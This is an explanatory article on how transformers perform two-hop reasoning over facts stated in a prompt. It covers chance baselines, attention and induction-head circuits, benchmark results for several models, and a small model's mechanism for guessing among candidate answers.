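# Two-hop reasoning over facts in a prompt: how transformers move from guessing among candidates to looking facts up in order

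## The task, the terms and the chance baselines

Two-hop reasoning in context is the task of answering a question by combining two facts that both stand in the text given to a language model (a program that computes, for any text, how probable each possible next word is). It is about the smallest problem in which the model has to use one retrieved fact to find another. The experimenter writes the facts, usually about arbitrary or invented names, and so knows exactly which lookups lead to the answer. A typical prompt, on a template from *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* by Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), runs as follows:

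> Adam is the father of Ben. David is the father of Erik. Ben is the father of Carl. Erik is the father of Frank. Therefore, Adam is the grandfather of

The right continuation is "Carl". One fact leads from Adam to Ben, and another leads from Ben to Carl. Each step from one entity to another through a stated fact is called a hop. Adam is the source entity, Ben the bridge entity and Carl the end entity. Together they form the target chain, because the question asks about Adam. David, Erik and Frank form a distractor chain, which has the same structure but is irrelevant to the question. The two chains are interleaved, with a sentence about Erik between the two facts about Ben, so joining neighbouring sentences does not produce the answer.

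Facts in the prompt can change from one prompt to the next, and the model can read them directly as it runs, whereas it must first recall facts stored in its weights (the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards). In both cases, the task is easier if the model may write down "Ben" before it answers, because only one hop then remains. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models failed completely to combine two invented facts learned separately in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) unless they wrote out the steps, but that accuracy rose above zero when the two facts appeared in the same training document or prompt. For facts in a prompt, though, accuracy should be compared with the score a model can reach by guessing, rather than with zero.

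### What guessing scores

Without David, Erik and Frank, the prompt would be a poor test of whether a model looks facts up. It would contain only "Adam is the father of Ben. Ben is the father of Carl" and the question. A model could then be right every time by picking Carl as the only man with no stated son, or by repeating the last name in the facts, without ever connecting Adam with Ben.

The shortcut no longer works once a distractor chain is added, because two men, Carl and Frank, now have no stated son, and only following the links shows which of them is in Adam's chain. The end entities of all the chains in a prompt are its candidates. The literature says a model is guessing at random when it gives each candidate about the same probability. Its accuracy is then one over the number of chains, which is 50% with two chains, 33.3% with three and 20% with five. Such a model has ruled out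 every source, every bridge and every word that does not occur in the prompt, and lacks only the connection between the question and one particular chain.

Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, states the birth years of three people, links each of them to another person born in the same year, and asks when one of the added people was born. He uses three chains because with two, a guess would score 50%. The three birth years are distinct and fall between 1950 and 2009. A model that guesses among the three years in the prompt would be right 33.3% of the time, while one that ignores the prompt and names any year in that range would be right less than 2% of the time. His one-hop companion task states five birth years and asks for one of them directly, so its baseline is 20%.

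A second measure, alongside accuracy, is the loss, which training reduces. For a single question, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer and ln is the natural logarithm. It is 0 when the model is certain and correct, and ln n when the model guesses evenly among n options, so it indicates how far the model has narrowed the options. Guo and colleagues train a small model on a version of the task in which each prompt consists of bare symbols from a vocabulary of 30: a start marker, ten facts of two symbols each, and the symbol that the question is about. The ten facts form five chains of two. They appear in random order, except that the first fact of a chain always precedes the second. Each prompt also reassigns the symbols, and there are about 2 × 10²⁰ ways to give fifteen roles to thirty symbols, so the model can't succeed by memorising prompts.

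| The model spreads its probability evenly over | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| all 30 symbols of the vocabulary | 3.3% | ln 30 = 3.40 |
| the 15 entities in a five-chain prompt | 6.7% | ln 15 = 2.71 |
| the end entities of five chains | 20% | ln 5 = 1.61 |
| the end entities of three chains | 33.3% | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| the end entities of two chains | 50% | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| the right answer alone | 100% | 0 |

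An untrained model's loss starts close to 3.40, as Guo and colleagues note, because the model gives every symbol about the same probability. The loss can then fall to 1.61, a little over halfway to zero, without the model following any links. A model that has learned only to recognise end entities should therefore produce a loss curve that falls steeply and then flattens near 1.61.

Top-choice accuracy and loss are both needed to judge a model. On two chains in random order, a model that always names the last end entity in the prompt with 99% confidence scores 50%, the same as guessing. Its average loss is about 2.3 instead of 0.69, because it gives the right answer very little probability half of the time. A model that gave the right end entity 51% and the wrong one 49% on every prompt would score 100% on accuracy, but its loss would be only slightly lower than that of a guess. With English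 prompts, some probability always goes to words that aren't candidates, such as "the", so the right answer can fall below 50% on two chains even though the model does not favour the wrong one. Comparing the probability of the right end entity with that of the wrong ones is therefore more informative than looking at the probability of the right one alone.

### How information moves inside a transformer

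Much of the research on this task examines what happens inside the model, because a guess among candidates and a real lookup can produce the same word. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that first cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum". When an answer has several tokens, Guo and colleagues score only the first. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in some large ones. A stack of layers then processes these vectors, one layer after another.

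Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so the vector at any token position is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have written there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier layers wrote. The token's own identity occupies only a small part of the available directions. The rest can hold information about other tokens, and Guo and colleagues call the directions that do so buffer space. At the word "Carl", for instance, the residual stream can hold "Carl" in one set of directions and "son of Ben" in another.

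Information gets from one position to another through attention. (The other part of a layer, a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately.) An attention head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, which encodes what the head is to match; a key, which encodes what the position offers for matching; and a value, which is the content to copy. To update position i, the head multiplies its query with the key of each position j, entry by entry, and sums the products into a score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. In the notation of Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast attention mechanisms*, the weight on position j is

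wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ),

and the head's result at position i is the sum of all values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose there are twenty tokens. If all scores are equal, each token gets 5% and the head copies a plain average, which is of little use for finding one particular fact. If one score rises to 4 while the other nineteen stay at 0, that token gets 74%. Modest changes in the scores can therefore turn a blur into a selection.

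Language models restrict this sum through causal masking, which lets a position draw on itself and earlier positions but not on later ones. At the first "Ben" in the worked prompt, the network can register that Adam is his father but nothing about Carl, who appears two sentences later. At "Carl" both facts of the chain are available, and at the final word of the prompt all four facts are. The order of the facts therefore determines where in the text a model could join them. Allen-Zhu's prompts give the birth years first and the same-year links afterwards, so the position of a year cannot hold information about the person a later sentence links to it, and the model can join the two facts only further on in the text.

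After the last layer, the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts these logits into probabilities, and the loss is calculated from the probability of the right token.

### The induction head as a single hop

The best-known circuit built from these parts is the induction head, which performs one hop. Elhage and colleagues found and named it in two-layer transformers. When token A has been followed by token B and A appears again, the circuit predicts B. It uses two attention heads in successive layers.

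1. The head in the earlier layer attends, at every position, to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into buffer space. The position of B now holds "B" and also "preceded by A".
2. At the second A, the head in the later layer forms a query from "A" and compares it with keys that it computes from the copied information. The key at B matches.
3. The later head copies the value at that position, which is the identity of B, and this raises the logit of B.

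According to Elhage and colleagues, the central trick is to shift the keys so that the head searches for A but attends to the token after it. One layer cannot do this. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out that B and the second A share no information at first, so there is nothing to match until a first layer has copied A to B's position. They trained a two-layer transformer on lists of items and labels, each ending with an item whose label the model had to supply, and could read the circuit directly off the weights. The first layer attends to the previous position, the second attends to the label that carries the matching item, and the output step produces that label.

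Induction heads work the same way whatever tokens A and B are. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language can't help. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and its output raises that token's logit. Looking up facts in a prompt requires this independence from content, because "Adam is the father of Ben" may be true in one prompt and false in the next.

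The induction circuit needs some adjustment before it can read facts. In English, the token after "Adam" is "is", so a literal induction head would return "is". The first head has to copy the subject of a sentence to its object, across the words between them. In the bare-symbol format, by contrast, nothing separates one fact from the next. The worked prompt becomes A B D E B C E F A, where D comes right after the first B, just as C comes right after the second. A head that copied the preceding token everywhere would wrongly record that B leads to D. It has to copy only from the first symbol of each pair to the second, which it can do by using position.

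With that in place, the circuit can make a single hop, from Adam to Ben. The position of "Carl" holds the note "son of Ben", which a query built from "Adam" does not match, however often the head repeats the search. Once a lookup has written "Ben" into the residual stream at the end of the prompt, a head in a later layer can build its query from "Ben" and match the note. The second head must be in a later layer because all heads in one layer read the same input at the same time, so none of them can use another's output. Counting the layer that does the copying, two hops in this style take three layers. Guo and colleagues found this sequential lookup in their small model after training. The other possibility is to join the two facts first, by copying "Adam" to Carl's position before the question is used, but that also requires one step to use the result of another.

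### Two instruments for looking inside

The logit lens applies the unembedding, which normally runs only after the last layer, to a vector from the middle of the network to show which tokens that vector favours. If "Ben" ranked high at the last token of the worked prompt in a middle layer and "Carl" ranked above it in later layers, that would be consistent with a sequential lookup. Lincroft and colleagues warn that the lens is an approximation, because later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and the model may rely on information that never appears among the top tokens.

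Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an internal vector (an activation). The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and stores the vector. They then run the model on a slightly different prompt, replace the corresponding vector with the stored one, and check whether the answer changes. For example, they could store the vector at the final position when the question is about David, insert it when the question is about Adam, and see whether the answer changes from "Carl" to "Frank".

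According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the direction of the transplant matters. Copying a vector from a run that works into one that fails tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original vector was necessary. The results can differ when an answer depends on two components at once, because restoring only one does not recover the answer but damaging either one breaks it. Patching also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. For example, a pair that swaps Adam for David in the question can locate the choice of chain, but not a component that only distinguishes end entities from bridges, since that component does the same work in both runs.

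## Prompt tests of pretrained models

The quickest way to test whether a pretrained model follows the links is to give it a prompt of this kind and check its answer, without examining its internals. Guo and colleagues did this with four publicly available models, and Allen-Zhu did it with models he had trained from scratch. All were base models, trained to continue text but not further trained to follow instructions or solve problems. In both experiments, the prompt stops just before the answer, so the model has to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

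### Six templates and one distractor chain

Guo and colleagues wrote six templates on four topics. In the table, A, B and C stand for the source, bridge and end entities.

| Topic | First fact | Second fact | The model must name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | A is B's mother | B is C's mother | A's grandchild |
| Kinship | A is B's father | B is C's father | A's grandchild |
| Geography | city A is in state B | state B is in country C | A's country |
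| Geography | person A lives in B | people in B speak C | A's language |
| Biology | species A is in genus B | genus B is in family C | A's family |
| Time zones | A keeps B's time | B is three hours ahead of C | the place A is three hours ahead of |

The paper classes the last template as arithmetic, but it needs no calculation, because the three hours never change and A has the same relation to C as B does.

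Each kind of entity has a list of twenty names. The language model DeepSeek-R1 invented the names of places and organisms, such as "Zorvath" and "Varnex", so that knowledge of the real world would be of little use. People have common English first names, and the languages are real. A model can still assign some names a higher probability for reasons unrelated to the facts in the prompt. It may give "English" a higher probability than "Bengali" after "speaks". It may also give "Glacidae" a higher probability as the name of a family, because the names of animal families end in -idae, although the random draw can just as well make Glacidae a genus. Over many prompts, these biases favour right and wrong answers equally often, but they can determine the answer to a single prompt.

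To build a prompt, Guo and colleagues fill a template once for each chain and shuffle the facts, keeping each chain's first fact before its second. They then add the unfinished conclusion and record the probability the model assigns to the correct end entity as the next token.

The tests mainly use Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. It gives the right end entity a high probability when the prompt contains a single chain, but that probability falls by about half in all four topics when one distractor chain is added. The single-chain result is weak evidence that the model can follow the links, since it could simply pick the only end entity. The drop is more informative, because a model that could follow the links should give the same answer when the prompt also mentions David, Erik and Frank.

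Carl's probability would fall by half if the model now split it evenly between Carl and Frank. But it could also fall by half if, for example, the lost probability went to the bridges, Ben or Erik, which would mean that the model no longer distinguished them from the men at the end of a chain. Telling these cases apart also requires the probability of Frank, the wrong end entity.

### Two to five chains, and three other models

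Guo and colleagues measured both probabilities on prompts with up to five chains, averaging over 1,000 prompts for each number of chains. Llama2-7B's probability for the right end entity drops sharply once the prompt includes a distractor chain, and it stays close to the average probability for a single wrong end entity whether there is one distractor chain or four.

With two chains, "Carl" gets half the probability it had alone, and "Frank" gets about as much as "Carl". Together they have roughly the probability that "Carl" had before, so little has gone to the bridges. The model can therefore still recognise end entities, but it gives no higher probability to the one that the question is about. The paper describes this as nearly uniform random guessing and compares it with a stage in the training of its small transformer.

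With one distractor chain, three base models from 2024 behave much like Llama2-7B: Llama3.1-8B from Meta, Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba and OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. With more distractor chains, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B lean towards the correct end entity, while OLMo-7B leans away from it. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models are close to the point at which their small transformer suddenly learns the task.

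Even a slight preference for the right end entity is informative, because the names, the order of the facts and the chain that the question picks out are all random. A model whose answers did not depend on the question would give the right end entity the same probability, on average, as each wrong one, even if it always chose the last chain or the shortest name. A gap larger than sampling noise therefore means that the question influences the answer. The slight preference in Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B is a sign of a real but weak connection between the question and its chain. If OLMo-7B's probability for the right end entity was truly below that for the wrong ones, it was also using the question, but in a way that made the right answer less likely, and "random guessing" would not describe it well.

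### What equal averages can hide

Equal averages for right and wrong answers show that the question has no overall effect on the model's choice, but they don't show what the model does with a particular prompt. The same averages can come from a model that hedges, giving Carl and Frank about the same probability every time, or from one with a fixed preference. The second model makes a confident choice every time for reasons unrelated to the question, and is right only when its choice happens to match the answer.

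One such preference could be for the last name in the list of facts. In these prompts, the first fact of a chain always comes before the second, so the last fact before the question is always the second fact of some chain and ends in an end entity. A model that merely repeated the last name would therefore name a candidate every time. It would seem to have learned to tell end entities from bridges and to be guessing among the end entities, even though it was only copying a name by its position.

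The table compares three imaginary models on two chains, one from Adam to Carl and one from David to Frank. The question is about either Adam or David, and the last name in the facts is either Carl or Frank, which makes four prompts. Each cell gives the model's probability for Carl, then for Frank. The remaining 10% goes to other words.

| Question about | Last name in the facts | Hedging | Fixed preference for the last name | Weak lookup with the same preference |
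|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Frank | 45%, 45% | 1%, 89% | 20%, 70% |
| Adam | Carl | 45%, 45% | 89%, 1% | 85%, 5% |
| David | Frank | 45%, 45% | 1%, 89% | 5%, 85% |
| David | Carl | 45%, 45% | 89%, 1% | 70%, 20% |
| **Mean for the right answer** | | 45% | 45% | 52.5% |
| **Mean for the wrong answer** | | 45% | 45% | 37.5% |

The first two models have the same averages, although they behave differently on every prompt. The third model's top choice is also always the last name, so it is right on two prompts out of four, no better than a coin toss. But the third model does use the question. When Frank is the last name, it gives Carl a probability of 20% if the question is about Adam and 5% if it is about David. Accuracy does not reflect this difference, but the mean probabilities show it as a gap of 15 points.

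Results for individual prompts would separate the three. For each prompt, one would calculate the right answer's share of the two candidates' combined probability. These shares would cluster near one half for the hedging model, and near zero and one for a model with a strong fixed preference. Sorting the prompts by the position of the right chain, or by the name of the right answer, would then show what the preference is for. It could also reveal another pattern that averages hide, in which a model follows the links when the two facts of a chain are adjacent but picks the wrong chain when a distractor comes between them.

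Pairs of prompts are even more informative. If only the question changes, from Adam to David, while the facts and their order stay the same, a model that looks facts up will change its answer, but a hedging model or one with a fixed preference will not. The change in ln(p(Carl)/p(Frank)) is a convenient measure because any constant preference for one of the names or positions cancels out. In the table, with Frank last, the change is 0 for the first two models and about 1.6 for the third. If the order of the facts changes instead and the question stays the same, the hedging model's probabilities do not change, while the model that prefers the last name reverses its choice.

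The averages that Guo and colleagues report for Llama2-7B fit two explanations equally well. The model may hedge, spreading probability over the candidates in each prompt, or it may have a fixed preference, such as for the last name. The difference hardly matters for the claim that the model fails to use the question, but it is important for the further claim that Llama2-7B guesses by the same internal process as the small transformer, because that process spreads probability over all the candidates in each prompt. A large model that confidently repeated the last name would match the small one only in its averages.

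### Birth years, with one hop and with two

Allen-Zhu tested two-hop questions while comparing transformers with linear models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of attending to every earlier token. He wanted to know which skills the usual benchmarks don't measure. He trained transformers and three families of linear models at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, each on about a trillion tokens of filtered web text. Each model was trained with and without Canon layers, a small addition that mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, which makes 24 configurations. He ran each configuration two or three times with different learning rates and reports the best score.

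His two birth-year tests are called 2-hop-L and 1-hop-L, where L is the number of tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text scattered between the statements. In the two-hop test, he pairs the three added people with the first three at random, in sentences of the form "X was born in the same year as Y". The question is always about the first person added in the two-hop test and the first person named in the one-hop test. He uses 1,000 prompts for each length. The model writes up to ten tokens, always choosing the most probable next token, and its answer counts as right if it contains the right year.

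| Test | Background text | Guessing | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | none | 20% | 99.1–100% | 99.1–100% |
| One hop | 500 tokens | 20% | 99.5–100% | about 72–98% |
| Two hops | none | 33.3% | about 50% at 8 billion parameters, otherwise within 5 points of guessing | within 5 points of guessing |
| Two hops | 500 tokens | 33.3% | most of the advantage at 8 billion parameters is gone | near guessing |

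The two-hop prompt without background text consists of seven short sentences, about 100 tokens. Every model can recall a birth year from a text of that length, but only the two largest transformers do clearly better than chance when the question takes one more step. Allen-Zhu reports that every architecture failed at two hops in an earlier round of his experiments, which used models of 1.3 billion parameters and a tenth of the training text. He also tried cities, colleges and full birth dates in place of years, other wordings and answer formats, and hybrids of transformers and linear models, but none of these made two-hop answers reliable.

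Sampling noise accounts for much of the scatter around 33.3%. With 1,000 prompts, a guessing model's score has a standard error of 1.5 points, and taking the best of two or three training runs raises the reported score slightly more. A score of 38% is therefore weak evidence of any skill, but 50% is about eleven standard errors above chance and can't be noise.

An accuracy of 50% has more than one possible explanation. If a model follows the link correctly in a share q of the prompts and guesses evenly in the rest, its accuracy is q + (1 − q)/3, which is 50% when q is one quarter. A model that never follows a link to the end, but rules out one of the two wrong years in every prompt and guesses between the remaining two, also scores 50%. Either way, the skill is fragile, because most of the advantage over guessing disappears with 500 tokens of background text. The same transformers still recall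 a stated birth year at least 99.5% of the time, so difficulty in finding a birth year among unrelated text can't explain the loss.

A model could end up guessing among the three years through an induction head. The question ends in the same words as the three sentences that state a birth year. A head that matched those words but ignored the name before them would find three earlier matches, each followed by a different year. Copying from all three would favour the years in the prompt over all other years without favouring the right one. Since the model always writes its most probable token, slight differences between the three would then decide the answer. Accuracy measured this way can't distinguish a model that gives the three years nearly equal probability from one that always gives the first year a very high probability. Prompts that differ only in the question would help here too, and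 they would be easy to run because Allen-Zhu has published the programs that generate the prompts, his evaluation outputs and the weights of the transformers.

The gap between one-hop and two-hop accuracy doesn't quite prove that the models fail at combining facts. 1-hop-L tests whether a model can go from a person to a stated year. The two-hop question also requires going from the new person to the one with the same birth year, and 1-hop-L contains no sentences linking two people in this way. A model that was poor at recalling this link would fail at two hops even if it combined facts perfectly. A test that ended the prompt with "X was born in the same year as" and asked for the name would settle this. If models did as well on that test as on 1-hop-L, their accuracy on the two separate lookups would predict a two-hop score of about 98%, and the whole drop to 33% would be due to combining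 the facts.

Allen-Zhu states the second-hop facts, the birth years, before the links, the reverse of the order that Guo and colleagues use. A transformer could therefore look up the year as it reads the link and store it with the new person's name, leaving only one lookup for the question. In the prompts about fathers and sons, it could register at "Carl" that his grandfather is Adam. Both orders let a model prepare the answer before it reaches the question, but base models do badly with both, so their difficulty does not depend on one particular order.

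The two tests also differ in how much a model must do before it can guess well. In the birth-year prompt, the candidates are the only years in the text, apart from any in the background, so a model can score 33.3% without understanding the chains. In a kinship prompt, the sources, bridges and end entities are all first names, and only their place in the chains sets the end entities apart. An even split between Carl and Frank, with little left for Ben and Erik, therefore requires either some grasp of which names end a chain or a habit that happens to work, such as repeating the last name.

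Together, the tests make it hard to attribute the result to one weak model. Llama3.1-8B has the same shape as the largest transformers that Allen-Zhu trained and was trained on about fifteen times as much text, yet it still only leans towards the right answer on Guo and colleagues' prompts. More text and more parameters seem to help, but slowly. Allen-Zhu concludes that training data should include examples of such reasoning early on.

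### Distractors that branch off the right chain

In both tests, the distractor chains share no entities with the target chain, so once a model has found Ben, only one fact in the prompt leads on from him. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) made the task harder and tested instruction-tuned models, including commercial ones.

They started from MuSiQue, a collection of questions that take two to four hops through paragraphs of text and come with the intermediate steps. A language model replaced the answer to each step with an invented entity and rewrote the paragraphs to match, so that nobody could answer from memory. It then added as many distractor chains as the question has hops, each leaving the right chain at a different hop. For example, if the question asks where a company's founder was born, one distractor chain would leave at the first hop, with a paragraph about another person connected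 with the company and then one about a place connected with that person. The other would keep the right founder and leave at the second hop, with a paragraph about, say, the town where the founder went to school. A model that found the founder and then took the nearest place name could answer with that town. The wrong answers are always of the same type as the right one, so a model cannot rule them out from the word "where" or "who" in the question.

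The table gives the percentage of answers that match the expected one exactly.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 45.1 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o | 43.8 | 36.7 | 31.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.5 | 39.7 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 38.3 | 31.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.8 | 30.1 | 20.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8 | 17.0 | 12.8 |
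| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 22.1 | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.9 | 15.5 | 7.4 |
| Longchat-13B-16k | 13.8 | 10.1 | 5.9 |

These models lose many points for reasons unrelated to the distractors, so the first column is not comparable with 33.3%, the score expected from guessing among a question's one right end and two distractor ends. Yun and colleagues measured two of the models in stages. Given only the original paragraphs that contain the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.1%. Its score fell to 50.9% with the invented entities, and to 47.7% with the distractor chains as well. For Qwen2.5-7B the three scores were 35.0%, 24.8% and 19.3%. Neither model answered any question correctly when given the question alone. Exact matching also lowers the scores in every condition, because it counts an answer as wrong if its wording differs slightly from the expected one.

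Comparing the stages gives a rough test for guessing. A model that could find the ends of the chains but not tell them apart would keep at most a third of its score once two or more distractor chains were present. Gemini 2.5 Pro would drop from 50.9% to 17% or less, and Qwen2.5-7B from 24.8% to about 8%. Their scores fell by only 3.1 and 5.5 points. (In the main results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 44.3% with distractors, which would make its loss 6.6 points, still far less than two thirds of its score.) So neither model was choosing evenly among the chains, and the invented facts lowered both models' scores more than the distractors did.

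This result looks much better than that of the base models, but the tests differ too. In the templates of Guo and colleagues, every chain contains the same relations and only the names connect the question to the right chain, whereas the distractor chains in CRiT-QA use different relations from the right chain. A model can reject the town where the founder went to school just by comparing the wording of the paragraph with that of the question, which is about a birthplace. Yun and colleagues also warn that a language model wrote both the altered paragraphs and the distractors, and that their style may make them recognizable.

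They also do not state whether the models could write out intermediate steps before answering, which is the most important detail for understanding what happens inside a model. Once a model has written down the bridge, only a single lookup remains, and even the smallest base models in the birth-year test did single lookups almost without error on short prompts. A model that scores near chance when it answers immediately may therefore still succeed when it writes out the steps, as many models now do by default. Success with written steps would not show that the same model could do both hops before its first word.

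The newest models in CRiT-QA, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The near-even split between candidates was measured in base models from 2023 to 2025 that had to answer immediately. A comparable test of a current model would give it the two-chain prompts of Guo and colleagues twice, first allowing only the answer and then allowing written steps, and compare its choices on each prompt.

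## How a small transformer guesses among the candidates

The outputs of Llama2-7B don't show whether it hedges between Carl and Frank or has a fixed preference that happens to be right half the time. Finding out by looking inside the model is difficult because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a two-hop circuit in a large model would involve many attention heads with complicated connections. They therefore trained a transformer with only three heads on the same kind of problem and examined it at several points in training. Before this model learns to follow links, it spreads its answer over the end entities of all the chains, by a process simple enough to work through by hand.

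### The model and its first 800 steps

The model has three layers with one attention head each, and its vectors have 256 entries. It uses the bare-symbol prompts introduced earlier, which have five chains and draw on a set of 30 symbols whose roles change from prompt to prompt. Each prompt is 22 symbols long, and the model has to predict the 23rd symbol, which is the answer.

Training lasts 10,000 steps, each on 512 newly generated prompts. The model has seen about 205,000 prompts by step 400 and about five million by the end, a tiny fraction of those possible. Guo and colleagues report that repeating the training with different random seeds gave consistent results.

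The training curve shows the average probability the model gives to four groups of symbols: the right end entity, the four wrong end entities, the other symbols in the prompt, and symbols not in the prompt. By about step 400, the model has learned to give the right end entity and the average wrong one about the same probability, higher than that of the other symbols. Around step 800, the probability of the right end entity rises abruptly, and the model soon answers almost perfectly.

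Like the Llama2-7B results, this curve shows averages, so it can't rule out a fixed preference. The loss discourages confident guesses based on such a preference, but the model's internals provide better evidence of hedging.

Most of that evidence concerns attention, because the multilayer perceptrons do almost nothing. Guo and colleagues skipped all of them at step 400 and again at step 10,000, and accuracy barely changed. At step 400 the model was only about 20% accurate, but if it had needed the perceptrons to tell end entities from bridges, skipping them would have left it guessing among ten symbols instead of five, and accuracy would have fallen to about 10%. The test can't show whether the perceptrons affect how evenly the model divides its guess among the five ends, since any division that ignores the question scores 20% on average.

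### Subtracting the parents from the children

Guo and colleagues call the first symbol of a fact the parent and the second the child. In the prompt about fathers and sons, the parent-child pairs are, in order, Adam and Ben, David and Erik, Ben and Carl, and Erik and Frank.

Adam and David appear only as parents, Ben and Erik appear once as a child and once as a parent, and Carl and Frank appear only as children. The candidates are therefore the children who are never parents. Removing every parent from the list of children (Ben, Erik, Carl, Frank) leaves Carl and Frank.

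A single attention head can't do this subtraction. Its attention weights are never negative, and it applies the same linear map to every symbol, so "Ben" contributes in the same direction whether it appears as a child or as a parent. A head that averaged over the children would score Ben and Carl equally, and one that averaged over all the names would score Ben highest because he appears twice. The subtraction needs two layers, so that the model can store a symbol's identity and the parents collected from earlier facts in different directions of the residual stream, then give them opposite signs.

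At around step 400, the circuit works as follows.

1. In the second layer, each child attends equally to all the parents before it, including its own, and copies a mixture of them into its buffer space. The position of "Carl" now holds "Carl" and, separately, a blend of "Adam", "David" and "Ben".
2. In the third layer, the question symbol at the end of the prompt attends equally to all the children and averages their values. The value of each child raises the logit of that child and lowers the logits of the parents it has collected.
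3. The unembedding and softmax turn the result into probabilities.

Both heads select by position. In the bare-symbol format, parents and children alternate after the start marker, so position alone distinguishes them.

The effect is easiest to see if each child counts as a vote of +1 for itself and −1 for every parent up to that point. The table applies this rule to the prompt above, with the children in order of appearance.

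| Child that votes | Adam | David | Ben | Erik | Carl | Frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erik | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carl | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Frank | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Carl and Frank tie for first place, so each gets about half the probability once the votes are strong enough. Ben and Erik lose the vote they gained as children because they also appear as parents. Guo and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with votes of +10 and −10 and get the same pattern, with one bridge at −10, the other at 0 and both end entities at +10.

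The end entities tie whatever order the facts come in. Each gets one vote, its own, and none against, because it is never a parent. A bridge gets one vote for itself, one against from the child in its second fact, and another against from every later child. Its total is therefore 0 if its second fact comes last and negative otherwise. Sources get only votes against.

However, whole votes are a simplification. Attention weights add up to one, so a child that attends equally to four parents takes in only a quarter of each. If a full share of a parent counts as −1, Ben loses a third of a vote through Carl and a quarter through Frank, and ends at about 0.42. Erik loses only a quarter and ends at 0.75. Carl and Frank still tie at 1, but their lead is much smaller. To bring Erik down to 0, the third layer has to weight the collected parents four times as heavily. With five chains, the last child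 divides its attention among ten parents, so canceling a bridge whose second fact comes last would take ten times the weight.

### The votes measured in the model

Guo and colleagues measured these votes by applying the logit lens to the third-layer value vectors of end entities, which hold the content that the question symbol copies from them. The table gives the average scores for three groups of symbols at three points in training.

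| Symbols that receive the vote | Step 0 | Step 400 | Step 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end entity itself | 0.01 | 7.14 | 11.50 |
| Bridges that come before it | 0.00 | −1.55 | −4.80 |
| Bridges that come after it | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

At step 0, the vectors don't raise or lower any symbol's score. By step 400, an end entity's vector strongly raises that entity's own score and more weakly lowers the scores of bridges that came earlier. The scores are logits, so a difference of 1.55 corresponds to a factor of about 4.7 in probability. If the model based its answer on one such vector alone, an earlier bridge would be about a fifth as probable as a symbol with a score of 0, and the end entity would be about 1,260 times as probable as that symbol.

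The scores for later bridges, which serve as a control, stay near zero, so the negative votes must depend on what the prompt has stated so far. If the model had learned a fixed penalty for certain symbols, their scores would be lower wherever they appeared in the prompt. The task also requires the votes to depend on the prompt, because a symbol that is a bridge in one prompt may be an end entity in the next.

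The score of −1.55 for earlier bridges shows that the value vectors of the end entities lower the scores of bridges, as the circuit described by Guo and colleagues requires. They would not do this if the model used only a simpler method, in which the question symbol collects all the parents itself in the second layer and subtracts them from the average of the children in the third. That method is possible because the question symbol can attend to every fact, and it would produce the same guess more neatly, with every bridge at exactly 0. The model could be using both methods at once.

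At step 400, the vote for the end entity is 4.6 times as large as the vote against an earlier bridge, so the cancellation is less complete than in the example with equal votes. The bridge's remaining score depends on the size of its vote for itself, which the table does not include. A separate measurement suggests that every symbol's vote favors itself. Guo and colleagues averaged each symbol's value vectors over 512 prompts, applied the output layer to the average, and found that it soon predicted the symbol itself with high probability.

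If bridges vote for themselves as strongly as end entities do, a bridge whose second fact comes last would keep a score of about 5.6, compared with 7.14 for an end entity. It would take five votes of −1.55 to push a bridge's score below zero. These figures are rough, since −1.55 is an average and a child near the end of the prompt probably votes less strongly against each of its many parents. They still suggest that at step 400, any probability that does not go to end entities should go mainly to bridges whose second fact comes late in the prompt. The training curve can't confirm this because it groups sources and bridges together.

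The scores also do not add up directly to the model's final logits. The question symbol averages ten value vectors, which would reduce an end entity's vote for itself from 7.14 to 0.71, and the network then rescales the result before the unembedding. The table is therefore better evidence of the votes' direction and relative strength than of exact probabilities.

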